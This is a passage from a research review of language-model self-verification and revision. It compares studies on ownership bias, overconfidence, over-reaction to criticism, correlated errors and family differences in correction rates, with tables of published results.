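Several differences in design could still affect the rates. Many of Silver's errors misstate a number given in the problem, so a model can recover by reading the problem again. In one example, a carton of ice cream holds 15 servings, but the altered opening gives the number as 20. Mistral's Nemo 12B then divided by 15 without mentioning the 20. This counts as a recovery, though its text doesn't show that the model detected an error. Tsui's GSM8K errors also include faulty plans and calculations, which are harder to fix by copying from the problem.

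Where the supplied text ends probably matters too. Silver's openings often break off mid-sentence, so the model has to continue, and sometimes it has not yet used the wrong number. Tsui's trivial questions come with a finished answer, so the model can stop there. The prompts seem less important, since neither Silver nor Tsui asked the models to look for errors, though Silver did ask for clearly presented reasoning.

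The choice of models explains much of the rest. R1 is a reasoning model, and Tsui also found little or no blind spot in reasoning models. QwQ, another reasoning model, recovered far more often from errors in its own opening than from errors in Llama's. Silver and colleagues found that QwQ often failed to start its usual self-checking after text in an unfamiliar style.

Both kinds of opening in this comparison appeared in the model's turn, but the model had written only one of them. The ordinary models recovered from both about equally often, so whatever makes an error in the model's turn harder to correct does not seem to depend much on the model having written the surrounding text.

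### Showing or hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested how showing a model its first answer affects whether it changes that answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, each with two options. A second prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also presented advice attributed to another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was hidden. The other model did not exist, so the experimenters could vary its advice freely.

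Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, it changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer, but the averages imply that it changed about 12% of hidden ones. Those changes occurred because the experiment used random sampling and the second prompt was worded differently.

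Keeping an answer when nothing new has come up is not a mistake, and most of Gemma's first answers were right. The change in confidence is better evidence of bias. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence as the probability Gemma gave to its first option, rescaled to improve calibration. Showing the answer raised this by about 21 percentage points, although the answer added no information about the city. Three further experiments narrowed down the cause:

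- When the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size, the effect disappeared. Gemma changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones.
- On a task of picking the even number from a pair, the experimenters replaced Gemma's answer with the wrong one. It changed 74.5% of these planted answers but only 8.8% of its real ones, so it was not simply copying.
- With invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt, the effect was about as large as before. It therefore does not come from Gemma trusting the prompt over its memory.

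The first of these is stronger evidence of ownership bias than Tsui's comparison, because the experimenters changed the attribution with a sentence instead of moving the answer into a user's message. But they also stated in the new prompt that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may have made its answer less persuasive. The result is consistent with Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models state higher confidence in answers that appear in the assistant's turn.

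Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when they could see them than when the answers were hidden. o1-preview, an early reasoning model, changed 18.1% of visible answers and 42.6% of hidden ones, so a reasoning model with a small blind spot in Tsui's sense may still favour its earlier answer. The o1-preview result comes from only 150 questions per condition.

### Stubborn when unchallenged, yielding when criticised

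Gemma's confidence in its first answer also affected whether it changed it, and the details show how much weight it gave to disagreement. Suppose a model has confidence p in its answer, and an adviser with accuracy a recommends the other option. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should become

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

With p = 0.8 and a = 0.7 this is 0.24/0.38, or 63%, so the model should keep its answer. In general it should switch only if p is below a. Gemma switched at much higher levels of confidence when its answer was hidden:

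| Accuracy of the opposing adviser | Confidence below which switching is rational | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The adviser in the first row is right half the time on a two-option question, so its advice provides no information. Yet Gemma usually changed its answer when this adviser disagreed, unless its confidence was above 77%. On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice moved it only 1.1 times as far. In the example above, confidence should fall 17 points from 80%. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to about 36% and reverse the answer.

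These two biases explain how the same model can seem both stubborn and easily swayed. Seeing its own answer raises a model's confidence, and without an objection nothing offsets that increase. An objection lowers its confidence too much, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Gemma 3 12B gave way less than half as often when it could see its answer. GPT-4o gave way 87.9% of the time with its answer hidden and 83.8% with it visible.

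Ordinary self-verification resembles the unchallenged case, since a neutral request to check an answer contains no objection. An instruction to find problems with the answer is closer to criticism, which may explain why such prompts made models abandon right answers in the study by Liu and colleagues. If so, stronger criticism would mainly change how readily a model rejects its answers and do little to help it tell wrong answers from right ones.

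Kumaran and colleagues suggest that preference training makes models too deferential to other people's views. But a model that was simply deferential would also give too much weight to agreement, and they found almost no sign of that. They also did not test models without preference training.

### Rising confidence in debates

A model's confidence can rise even as another model argues against it. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win*, staged 60 debates on policy questions between ten models. After each of three speeches, both sides privately estimated their chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two estimates should average 50%. They averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended with at least 75% confidence.

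Differences in skill cannot explain the result, because it also appeared when models debated copies of themselves:

| Debate | After opening | After closing |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Copies of the same model | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies, told that the odds were exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Prompt to consider why the opponent could win | 67.0% | 70.1% |

This looks like the opposite of what happened to Gemma, but differences between the tasks could explain it. In the latitude experiment, models had to pick the true option, and the adviser was presented as a source with a known accuracy. The debaters had to defend an assigned side against an opponent assigned to disagree. They also rated their chances right after writing a new speech, before seeing the opponent's speech from the same round, so their own arguments were the most recent they had seen. The better results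 with the last prompt fit this explanation, since it made the models consider the other side before rating their chances.

The debates measured models' confidence in winning, which can rise without a model becoming more certain that its side is right. They also had no condition that attributed a debater's speeches to someone else. They are good evidence that models can grow more confident when opposed, but they don't show that this happens because the arguments are their own.

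## Why weaker models verify less accurately, and what strength does not fix

Models miss some errors no matter who seems to have written them. They often check an answer by solving the question again, so a model that got it wrong the first time may well repeat the mistake. Stronger models answer more questions correctly and therefore give more accurate verdicts overall, but they aren't necessarily good at catching their own errors, which tend to be harder to spot and likely to recur on a second attempt.

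### Checking by solving again

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 instruction-tuned models write out their reasoning and then judge whether answers were correct. The models tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the given answer with their own. When they rejected a correct answer, it was often because their own solution was wrong. On hard problems, another language model that read the reasoning found a solving mistake in 39.1% of these rejections.

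*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes a similar finding from an earlier study with 160 business and finance questions. Without a reference answer, models agreed with expert graders mainly on questions they could answer correctly themselves.

An invented example shows how this limits verification. Suppose a model checks an answer by solving the question again from scratch, and calls the answer correct only if the two attempts match. Each attempt is right with probability a, independently of the other. If both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer with probability s. The model then approves a right answer with probability a, and a wrong one with probability (1 − a)s. The share of verdicts that are correct is

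a·a + (1 − a)·[1 − (1 − a)s]

| Questions solved (a) | Wrong attempts that coincide (s) | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 80% | 6% | 83% |
| 40% | 30% | 40% | 18% | 65% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 16% | 81% |
| 40% | 80% | 40% | 48% | 47% |

In the last row, the model approves a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. Of the answers it approves, 36% are right, compared with 40% of all its answers, so keeping only the approved ones would lower its accuracy.

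The table also shows that a stronger model may be only slightly better at detecting its own errors. If a model goes from solving 40% of questions to solving 80%, but its wrong attempts coincide 80% of the time instead of 30%, the share of its wrong answers that it approves falls only from 18% to 16%.

A model's attempts at the same question are not independent, because some questions are harder for it than others. Suppose a model always solves four questions out of five and always gives the same wrong answer to the fifth. Its second attempt matches its first, so it approves every answer. Its verdicts are 80% correct, but it detects no errors. A real verifier also sees the first answer, which may bias its second attempt towards that answer.

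A model's check can be far from independent of its first answer. Gemma 3 27B approved 68% of its wrong trivia answers. Given its trivia accuracy of 75.5%, it would have approved at most 24.5% of them if it had solved each question again independently. It gave its verdicts without written reasoning, so it may not have solved the questions again at all.

Several studies have sampled repeated answers without showing the model its earlier ones, which tests more directly whether errors recur. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models and collected 74,944 answers. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. The effect remained when Althoubi looked only at the problems each mode got wrong. Reasoning can therefore make a model more accurate while making its remaining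 errors more likely to recur.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) collected 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions and found confident errors that recurred across samples and across models from different companies. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), four models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, made ten errors in total on a 77-question law school admission test. A majority vote over five samples corrected only two.

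### Models that can solve a problem but not check it

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) tested four instruction-tuned models, of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, on word problems that required adding two single-digit numbers. Each problem came with a worked solution, and the model had to complete a sentence stating whether the solution was valid. All four models could compute every sum correctly, so solving the problem again would have been a perfect check.

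Some solutions contained an inconsistent error, such as 5 + 8 = 16 followed by the conclusion that Jane has 13 apples. Qwen2.5 1.5B, the weakest of the four models at this task, correctly judged about 60% of pairs containing one such solution and one correct solution. That fell to 12% when the error was consistent, with 16 in both places, mainly because the model called the faulty solutions valid. The other three models also had great difficulty with consistent errors.

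Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the problem to attention heads, which pass information between tokens. Certain heads in the lower and middle layers respond to whether the two numbers match, but the correct sum becomes readable only in later layers, after this comparison. Qwen's accuracy on consistent errors rose by around 81 percentage points when the researchers copied activations from layer 22 back into layer 1. This is good evidence that the model had the right answer but didn't use it for the check.

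The finding may not extend to larger models or harder problems. The models also gave their verdicts immediately, whereas a verifier that writes out its reasoning can compute the sum first and then compare it with the proposed answer. Still, the finding shows that a model can fail to verify an answer to a problem it is able to solve.

Training results point the same way. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* compares three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models before and after 1,000 steps of training either to solve mathematics problems or to judge their own solutions. The models then judged solutions written by another model, with these accuracies:

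| Starting model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training the two smaller models to solve problems did not meaningfully improve their verification. The same training improved the 7B model's verification almost as much as verification training did. Learning to solve problems may therefore help verification more in larger models, but three models from one family are too few to establish this.

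### Difficulty, solver strength and verifier strength

Zhou and colleagues used each of their 15 models as both a solver and a verifier on 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, knowledge and reasoning about text. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it. This let them separately vary the problem's difficulty, the solver's strength and the verifier's strength, which usually change together.

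Verifiers approved more correct answers as problems got easier, as the invented example predicts. The example also predicts that verifiers catch more errors on easier problems, unless wrong attempts give the same answer more often on those problems, but error detection in the experiment showed no clear trend with difficulty.

Solver strength mattered much more for error detection. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 72B flagged 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3 32B. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern. To keep the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every solver had made at least one error.

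Weak solvers often contradicted themselves or made other visible slips. Strong solvers were more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. A language model that reviewed the solutions found fewer surface errors in the stronger solvers' work, which supports this explanation. Faulty benchmark answers could also contribute, since they would make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors.

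Stronger verifiers were better overall, but the benefit depended on the problem. Zhou and colleagues scored verifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers approved and the share of wrong answers flagged. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's own solving ability. It levelled off at around 65% on hard mathematics problems and barely rose on hard problems in the other two areas. On easy problems, the best solvers scored much higher than the rest.

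As a model gets stronger, it gets better at checking its own work, but its errors also become harder to detect. The share of its errors that it catches may therefore rise, fall or stay the same.

### The earlier finding that self-verification improves with scale

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, reported a more encouraging trend in pretrained models. Each model wrote 128 answers to a question and then scored them. The researchers measured the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of the high-scoring answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. A positive gap means the model's scores help pick out right answers.

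They report a zero or negative gap in the smallest models with nearly all scoring methods, naming Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B. Their published GSM8K results show this clearly only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B. When the other two wrote out their reasoning before scoring, the gaps were positive but tiny, between 0.16 and 0.72 percentage points.

Song and colleagues also calculated a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room left for improvement. When the models reasoned before giving a score from 1 to 10, this relative gap generally grew with the computation used for pretraining. The absolute gap did not, as the results for Qwen-2 on GSM8K show:

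| Model | Accuracy | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2% | 0.64 | 1.6% |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 48.8% | 2.78 | 10.0% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 76.4% | 1.97 | 13.7% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7% | 2.08 | 14.3% |

The 72B model's scores raised accuracy by less than the 1.5B model's did, but the 72B model had far fewer errors to remove. The relative gap is the fairer measure of how well a model removes its remaining errors, while the absolute gap measures how much accuracy a user would gain.

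The trend also depends on the scoring method. When models scored answers by the probability of the word "Correct", without reasoning, Qwen-1.5 7B had a gap of 7.4 points on one version of the test, while the larger Qwen-1.5 14B had a gap of −5.6. Even with reasoning, the most common score was 10 out of 10 in every model whose scores the researchers plotted, so models can tend to approve their own answers before any instruction tuning.

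Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, also found that very weak models gain little from their own verdicts. They trained instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models to prefer solutions the models themselves had approved, then tested them on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Accuracy rose from 7.8% to 8.4% for the 1B model and from 31.0% to 40.7% for the 4B model. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model needs a starting accuracy of about 30% for this training to work, but they tested no Gemma model that started between 7.8% and 31.0%, so the threshold could be much lower.

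### Thirty-seven models checking themselves and each other

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. Sixteen were pretrained, and the other 21 were post-trained, or trained further after pretraining. The post-trained models included the instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, the Qwen3 reasoning models, and a "DeepSeek" family of Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

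Each verifier reasoned in writing before giving its verdict, and Lu and colleagues grouped the results by who had solved the problem:

- the verifier itself (self-verification)
- another model from the same family
- a model from a different family

Among the post-trained models, better solvers gave more accurate verdicts in all three groups. But they also approved a larger share of their own wrong answers and of wrong answers from models in their own family. They approved a slightly smaller share of wrong answers from other families. Verifier gain was largest across families and smallest for self-verification, where it did not increase with solving ability.

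The prompt described the verifier as a teacher and the answer as a student's, so ownership bias can't easily explain these results. The model still has the same knowledge and habits of reasoning that produced the error.

Some of the difference between the three groups probably comes from solver strength. Zhou and colleagues found that better solvers make errors that are harder to detect. A strong model could therefore approve more of its own errors without favoring its own reasoning. When the verifier is a strong Qwen3 model, the solvers from other families are also weaker on average, so their errors are easier to spot and they have more room to improve, both of which raise verifier gain. Isolating the effect of family would require comparing solvers of equal accuracy on the same problems.

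#### Similar solutions

Lu and colleagues also tested whether verifiers favour solutions that resemble their own. They took the three smallest models from each post-trained family, which gave 24 pairs within families and 108 across them. They then used numerical representations of the text to measure how similar each pair's solutions were.

The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one approved the other's wrong answers. Across model families, verifier gain fell as similarity rose, but within families the gains were too small to show a strong relationship. These correlations don't show that similarity causes poor verification. Two strong reasoning models may write similar solutions and also make errors that are hard to detect.

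*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) offers separate evidence that models share errors. On one set of multiple-choice tests, two closely related Llama models chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so choosing among them at random would have produced agreement a third of the time. Agreement on errors was higher between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. If a verifier works by solving the problem again and makes the same error, it will confirm the wrong answer.

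#### Pretrained and post-trained Qwen models

Lu and colleagues compared pretrained and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Post-training raised average solving accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. In self-verification, the post-trained models rejected fewer right answers but approved more wrong ones, and had lower verifier gain. Their verifier gain rose when they checked answers from other model families, especially for Qwen3.

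Verifier gain tends to fall as accuracy rises, but that doesn't explain the higher approval rate for wrong answers, which may again reflect errors that are harder to detect. Lu and colleagues attribute the changes mainly to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, but the released models also had other training. They also discarded outputs without a properly marked final answer, which could affect the comparison if pretrained models omitted the marking more often.

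#### Checking while solving

Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from verifying their own answers. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because the models already check their work while solving. To test this, they searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one of these phrases appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

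This fits their explanation, but the count doesn't measure whether the checks corrected anything. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* cites later analyses that found most such checking has little effect on the final answer. In the reasoning models Cheng and colleagues studied, repeated checks also rarely changed the answer. A better test would stop the same model from checking while it solves, then measure whether the separate check becomes more useful.

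### Why the two scaling results differ

Song and colleagues found that self-verification improves with scale, but Lu and colleagues found no such improvement in the gain from self-verification. Lu and colleagues point out that Song's study used older models, and that older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 also had larger gains in their own experiment. Models that rarely check their work while solving a problem benefit more from a separate check.

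The conflict also comes partly from the different measures used. Verifier gain is an absolute difference in accuracy, and the absolute gap did not grow with scale in the earlier study either, although the relative gap did.

The two studies also tested different kinds of models. Song and colleagues chose pretrained models for their main results. When they repeated part of the experiment on instruction-tuned models, the relative gap no longer grew steadily with scale for Qwen-1.5 or Qwen-2.5. It did for Llama-2, but they tested only three Llama-2 models. The two studies' results are therefore compatible. Pretraining on a larger scale seems to help a model sort its own answers, but doesn't guarantee a larger benefit from self-verification after further training.

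### Which tasks are easier to check

Re-solving matters less when there is a quicker way to check an answer. Checking a completed Sudoku grid means confirming that no number repeats in any row, column or box, which is much easier than solving the puzzle. Lu and colleagues see no such shortcut for the product of two matrices, where a model has to do much the same calculation again.

In the experiment, verification helped most with Sudoku, logical formulas and two sets of mathematics problems, and less with matrix multiplication, everyday knowledge and specialist knowledge. When another model did the checking, gains were larger on tasks that models solved more often. Self-verification gains did not follow this pattern and were small on every task.

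Even a quick check requires some ability. Song and colleagues gave pretrained models 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its answers by its own scores raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing, although the rules for checking a grid are simple and the prompt explained them. Size alone was not enough, since filtering slightly lowered the accuracy of Llama-3 70B.

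Checking an answer to a factual question usually takes the same knowledge as giving one. Song and colleagues found gaps between −2.3 and 0.8 points on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, for pretrained models from several families. They scored these answers without reasoning, which was their less reliable method for mathematics.

Gemma's verifier gain of about 6 points on trivia doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the two figures measure different abilities. Song and colleagues compared answers to the same question, while the Gemma figure pools answers to different questions. A model could produce a verifier gain by approving its answers on familiar topics and flagging those on unfamiliar ones, even if it couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

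Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) show in *The Future of Facts* that models can sometimes recognise facts they can't recall. They trained eight models from four families on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to accept the right cure and reject a wrong one before they could name the cure. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to verify also held up better than their ability to answer.

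Davidson and colleagues then replaced the original facts with new ones. The models started giving the new answers but continued to approve the old ones as well. In a separate test on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models could again verify some facts that they couldn't produce. They could both produce and verify better-documented facts.

These results show that verifying facts can be easier than recalling them, but the test was easier than self-verification because Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers. A model checking itself has to reject the answer it ranked as most plausible.

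## Differences between model families of similar size

Models of about the same size can differ severalfold in how often they correct a wrong answer when asked to try again. A model family is a group of models that one developer releases under a shared name, such as Llama 3 or Qwen2.5, usually in several sizes. Models in a family tend to share pretraining data and later training methods. Differences between families in either of these, or in how well the models do on the test, could make one family revise more than another.

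### What to hold constant

A fair comparison gives every model the same questions, prompt and decoding settings. The models should also have similar initial accuracy, because the questions a stronger model gets wrong tend to be harder. A stronger model may therefore have a lower Critique Score (CS), the share of its wrong first answers that it corrects, without being worse at revising.

The models should also be at the same stage of training, which may not be clear from their names. The company DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek 7B itself, but it made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B by further training a Llama model on text from its reasoning model R1. The second model therefore belongs to the Llama family by pretraining and to the DeepSeek family by later training.

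The limit on reply length can also change which model family looks better. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B multiple-choice questions from MMLU and objected to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Each model then wrote a reply before giving its final answer. Short replies ended after 96 tokens for Qwen3 8B and 256 for OLMo 2 7B, and full replies could run to 1,024 tokens for both.

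| | Short replies | Full replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B: wrong answers corrected | 21.8% | 43.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B: wrong answers corrected | 27.3% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 8B: right answers abandoned | 13.0% | 12.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B: right answers abandoned | 16.9% | 19.7% |

OLMo 2 corrected fewer errors than Qwen3 with full replies but more with short ones, where its longer length limit gave it an advantage. When the models had to answer immediately, without reasoning, OLMo 2 never changed an answer, while the smaller Qwen3 4B corrected 13.8% of its errors.

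The full replies give the better comparison. Qwen3's lead there probably isn't due to easier errors, because it started from higher accuracy (70.5% against 59.0%). However, the size of the gap is uncertain because OLMo 2's correction rate is based on only about 205 wrong answers. OLMo 2 also opened 80% of its full replies with a concession such as "You're right" but abandoned only a fifth of its right answers, so counting concessions would greatly overstate how readily it changed its answers.

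### Five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters

The main comparison of CS and Confidence Level (CL, the share of right first answers that stay right) across families comes from Yang and colleagues and dates from December 2024, so its models are now old. All of them were instruction-tuned. The second prompt simply repeated the question. On GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, the five small open models scored as follows:

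| Model | First answer right | Second answer right | CL | CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0% | 78.1% | 91.7% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.9% | 92.4% | 99.4% | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 61.2% | 60.9% | 95.9% | 5.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.1% | 51.1% | 90.9% | 11.0% |
| GLM4 9B | 64.9% | 63.7% | 87.9% | 19.0% |

The share of its errors that Llama 3 corrected was eight times DeepSeek's and three times Qwen2.5's. Qwen2.5 almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one, but its initial accuracy was 21 points higher than Llama 3's, so the two are poorly matched. Llama 3 70B is closer to Qwen2.5 in accuracy, at 90.7%, and its CS was 48.1%. Qwen2.5 having fewer errors therefore doesn't fully explain the gap between it and Llama 3 on this test.

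Random sampling could account for some of the gap. Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from each open model using its developer's recommended settings, which can differ between developers. The study had no baseline run in which models answered twice without seeing their first answer.

The GLM4 row may contain an error. Its two accuracies are identical to those the paper gives for the same model on a programming test. The paper's rescaled score for GLM4 on GSM8K is also above 0.5, which would mean accuracy rose, but the listed accuracies fall.

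Two other tests, BoolQ (a set of yes/no questions) and MMLU, show which contrasts persist. For both, Yang and colleagues read the open models' answers directly from the probabilities of the options, so the models did not write out their reasoning.

| Model | MMLU: first answer right | MMLU: CL | MMLU: CS | BoolQ: first answer right | BoolQ: CL | BoolQ: CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.2% | 94.9% | 13.1% | 62.3% | 86.0% | 29.8% |
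| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.0% | 93.3% | 18.0% | 58.8% | 93.9% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 47.8% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 57.8% | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.2% | 98.4% | 2.3% | 61.4% | 98.5% | 5.4% |
| GLM4 9B | 63.5% | 83.3% | 32.1% | 61.1% | 77.1% | 45.5% |

DeepSeek's low rate of revision is the most stable result, with a CS of no more than 6.1% on any of the study's six tests. GLM4 had the highest CS of the five models on four tests but the lowest on the instruction-following test. Llama 3 had a higher CS than Qwen2.5 on four tests but a lower one on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. On the programming test, Llama 3's revisions lowered its accuracy because they broke 22% of its correct programs, compared with 3.5% for Qwen2.5.

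BoolQ allows the cleanest comparison because the five models' initial accuracies were within five points of each other. It has only two possible answers, so changing a wrong answer always makes it right, and CS is the share of wrong answers that the model changed. If keeping an answer counts as approving it, we can use signal detection theory to calculate a sensitivity (d′) and a criterion (c) from CL and CS. By this rough calculation, d′ is between 0.46 and 0.63 for Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Mistral and GLM4, while c ranges from −0.4 for GLM4 to −1.9 for Mistral. These four families seem to differ mostly in how readily they change any answer and very little in how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. DeepSeek is the exception, since it changed 1.2% of both its right and its wrong answers, which gives a d′ of zero.

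The ban on reasoning may make DeepSeek and Mistral seem less likely to revise their answers than they otherwise would be. In Lee's experiment, OLMo 2 never revised its answers under a similar ban, but corrected a third of its errors when it could write a full reply. On GSM8K, where the models did reason, Mistral's CL was no higher than Llama 3's.

Yang and colleagues concluded that models from the same series behave alike. Their CS figures for small and large versions support this on GSM8K but much less on BoolQ:

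| Family | GSM8K | MMLU | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | 44.9%, 48.1% | 13.1%, 16.2% | 29.8%, 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | 14.5%, 7.5% | 18.0%, 13.5% | 13.8%, 41.5% |
| DeepSeek, 7B and 67B | 5.6%, 3.7% | 1.3%, 12.9% | 1.2%, 23.4% |

On BoolQ, Qwen2.5 72B resembles Llama 3 more than it resembles Qwen2.5 7B. A model's family is a fair guide to how a larger model will behave on GSM8K, but on other tasks the larger model needs to be tested.

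### Newer families

More recent studies also find large differences, although none repeats the 2024 comparison with current models of equal size. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues tested how easily seven models give up correct answers in *Who Flips?* (2026). They used 2,052 MMLU questions, with temperature set to zero and no extended reasoning. When a model answered correctly, they showed it an argument for a wrong option and asked the question again. The same model had written the argument on request in a separate session. In another condition, they also told the model that the argument was its own.

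| Model | Right answers abandoned | Change when told the argument was its own (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39.3% | +15.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.3% | +18.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.5% | +2.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | +4.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | +7.0 |

Llama 3.1 8B abandoned its answers more than twice as often as Qwen3.5 9B. Larger Qwen3.5 models did so less often, but size did not predict stability across families, since Llama 3.3 70B abandoned its answers almost twice as often as Qwen3.5 9B. The Llama models are also older, so the comparison mixes differences between developers with progress over time.

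How often models changed their answers depended more on which model was challenged than on which model wrote the argument. Each model had faced its own arguments, and some might have faced better ones, so Nikeghbal and colleagues showed models one another's arguments. The identity of the challenged model explained 76.7% of the variation, and the identity of the model that wrote the argument explained 12.0%.

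These figures cover only right answers, so they measure something like CL under pressure and don't measure CS. A model that accepts almost any argument might also accept a good one. The last column adds to the evidence on ownership bias, since every model was more easily persuaded by an argument when told it had written the argument itself, even though the argument contradicted its current answer. The effect was large in the two smaller Qwen3.5 models and tiny in Gemma 4. Llama 3.1 8B had almost no room for an increase.

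CL and CS can be calculated for large commercial and open models from the counts that Stav and colleagues published. DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite have the most closely matched starting accuracy, although their sizes may be very different. Each model answered questions from BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and wrote a critique before revising.

| Model | Type of question | First answer right | CL | CS |
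|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open-ended | 35% | 93% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Open-ended | 38% | 75% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Multiple-choice | 39% | 92% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Multiple-choice | 42% | 77% | 27% |

DeepSeek V3.1 was more cautious than Gemini and kept far more of its right answers on both open-ended and multiple-choice questions. On the open-ended questions, it corrected errors almost as often as Gemini did, so its accuracy rose by 12 points, compared with 5 for Gemini. On the multiple-choice questions, it corrected fewer than half as many errors as Gemini, and Gemini gained slightly more accuracy. These opposite results within one benchmark are a good reason not to rank model families by a single test.

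### Families as judges of their own answers

Families also differ in how well they judge an answer without revising it. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod had five small models choose among the options of multiple-choice questions and then measured P(True), the probability each model gave to its choice being correct. ARC-Challenge contains difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions. The table compares the AUROC of P(True) with that of the answer's log-probability, either averaged over its tokens or summed. It shows the two models of similar size:

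| Model | Test | Accuracy | Average log-probability | P(True) | Summed log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | ARC-Challenge | 60.2% | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | ARC-Challenge | 27.8% | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TruthfulQA | 52.9% | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | TruthfulQA | 40.1% | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

Self-verification ranked Qwen2.5's answers much better than average log-probability did on ARC-Challenge and modestly better on TruthfulQA. It ranked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's answers worse on both tests. The drop on TruthfulQA is clear, but the drop on ARC-Challenge may be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.100 to 0.002.

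The distilled model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge is barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Phalod scored the wording of each option without letting the models reason, a method poorly suited to a reasoning model. On ARC-Challenge, P(True) raised the AUROC by about 0.2 or more in the three models that answered about half or more of the questions correctly, and made no clear difference in the two that scored about 28%. Much of the apparent difference between families may therefore come from how well each model could do this test.

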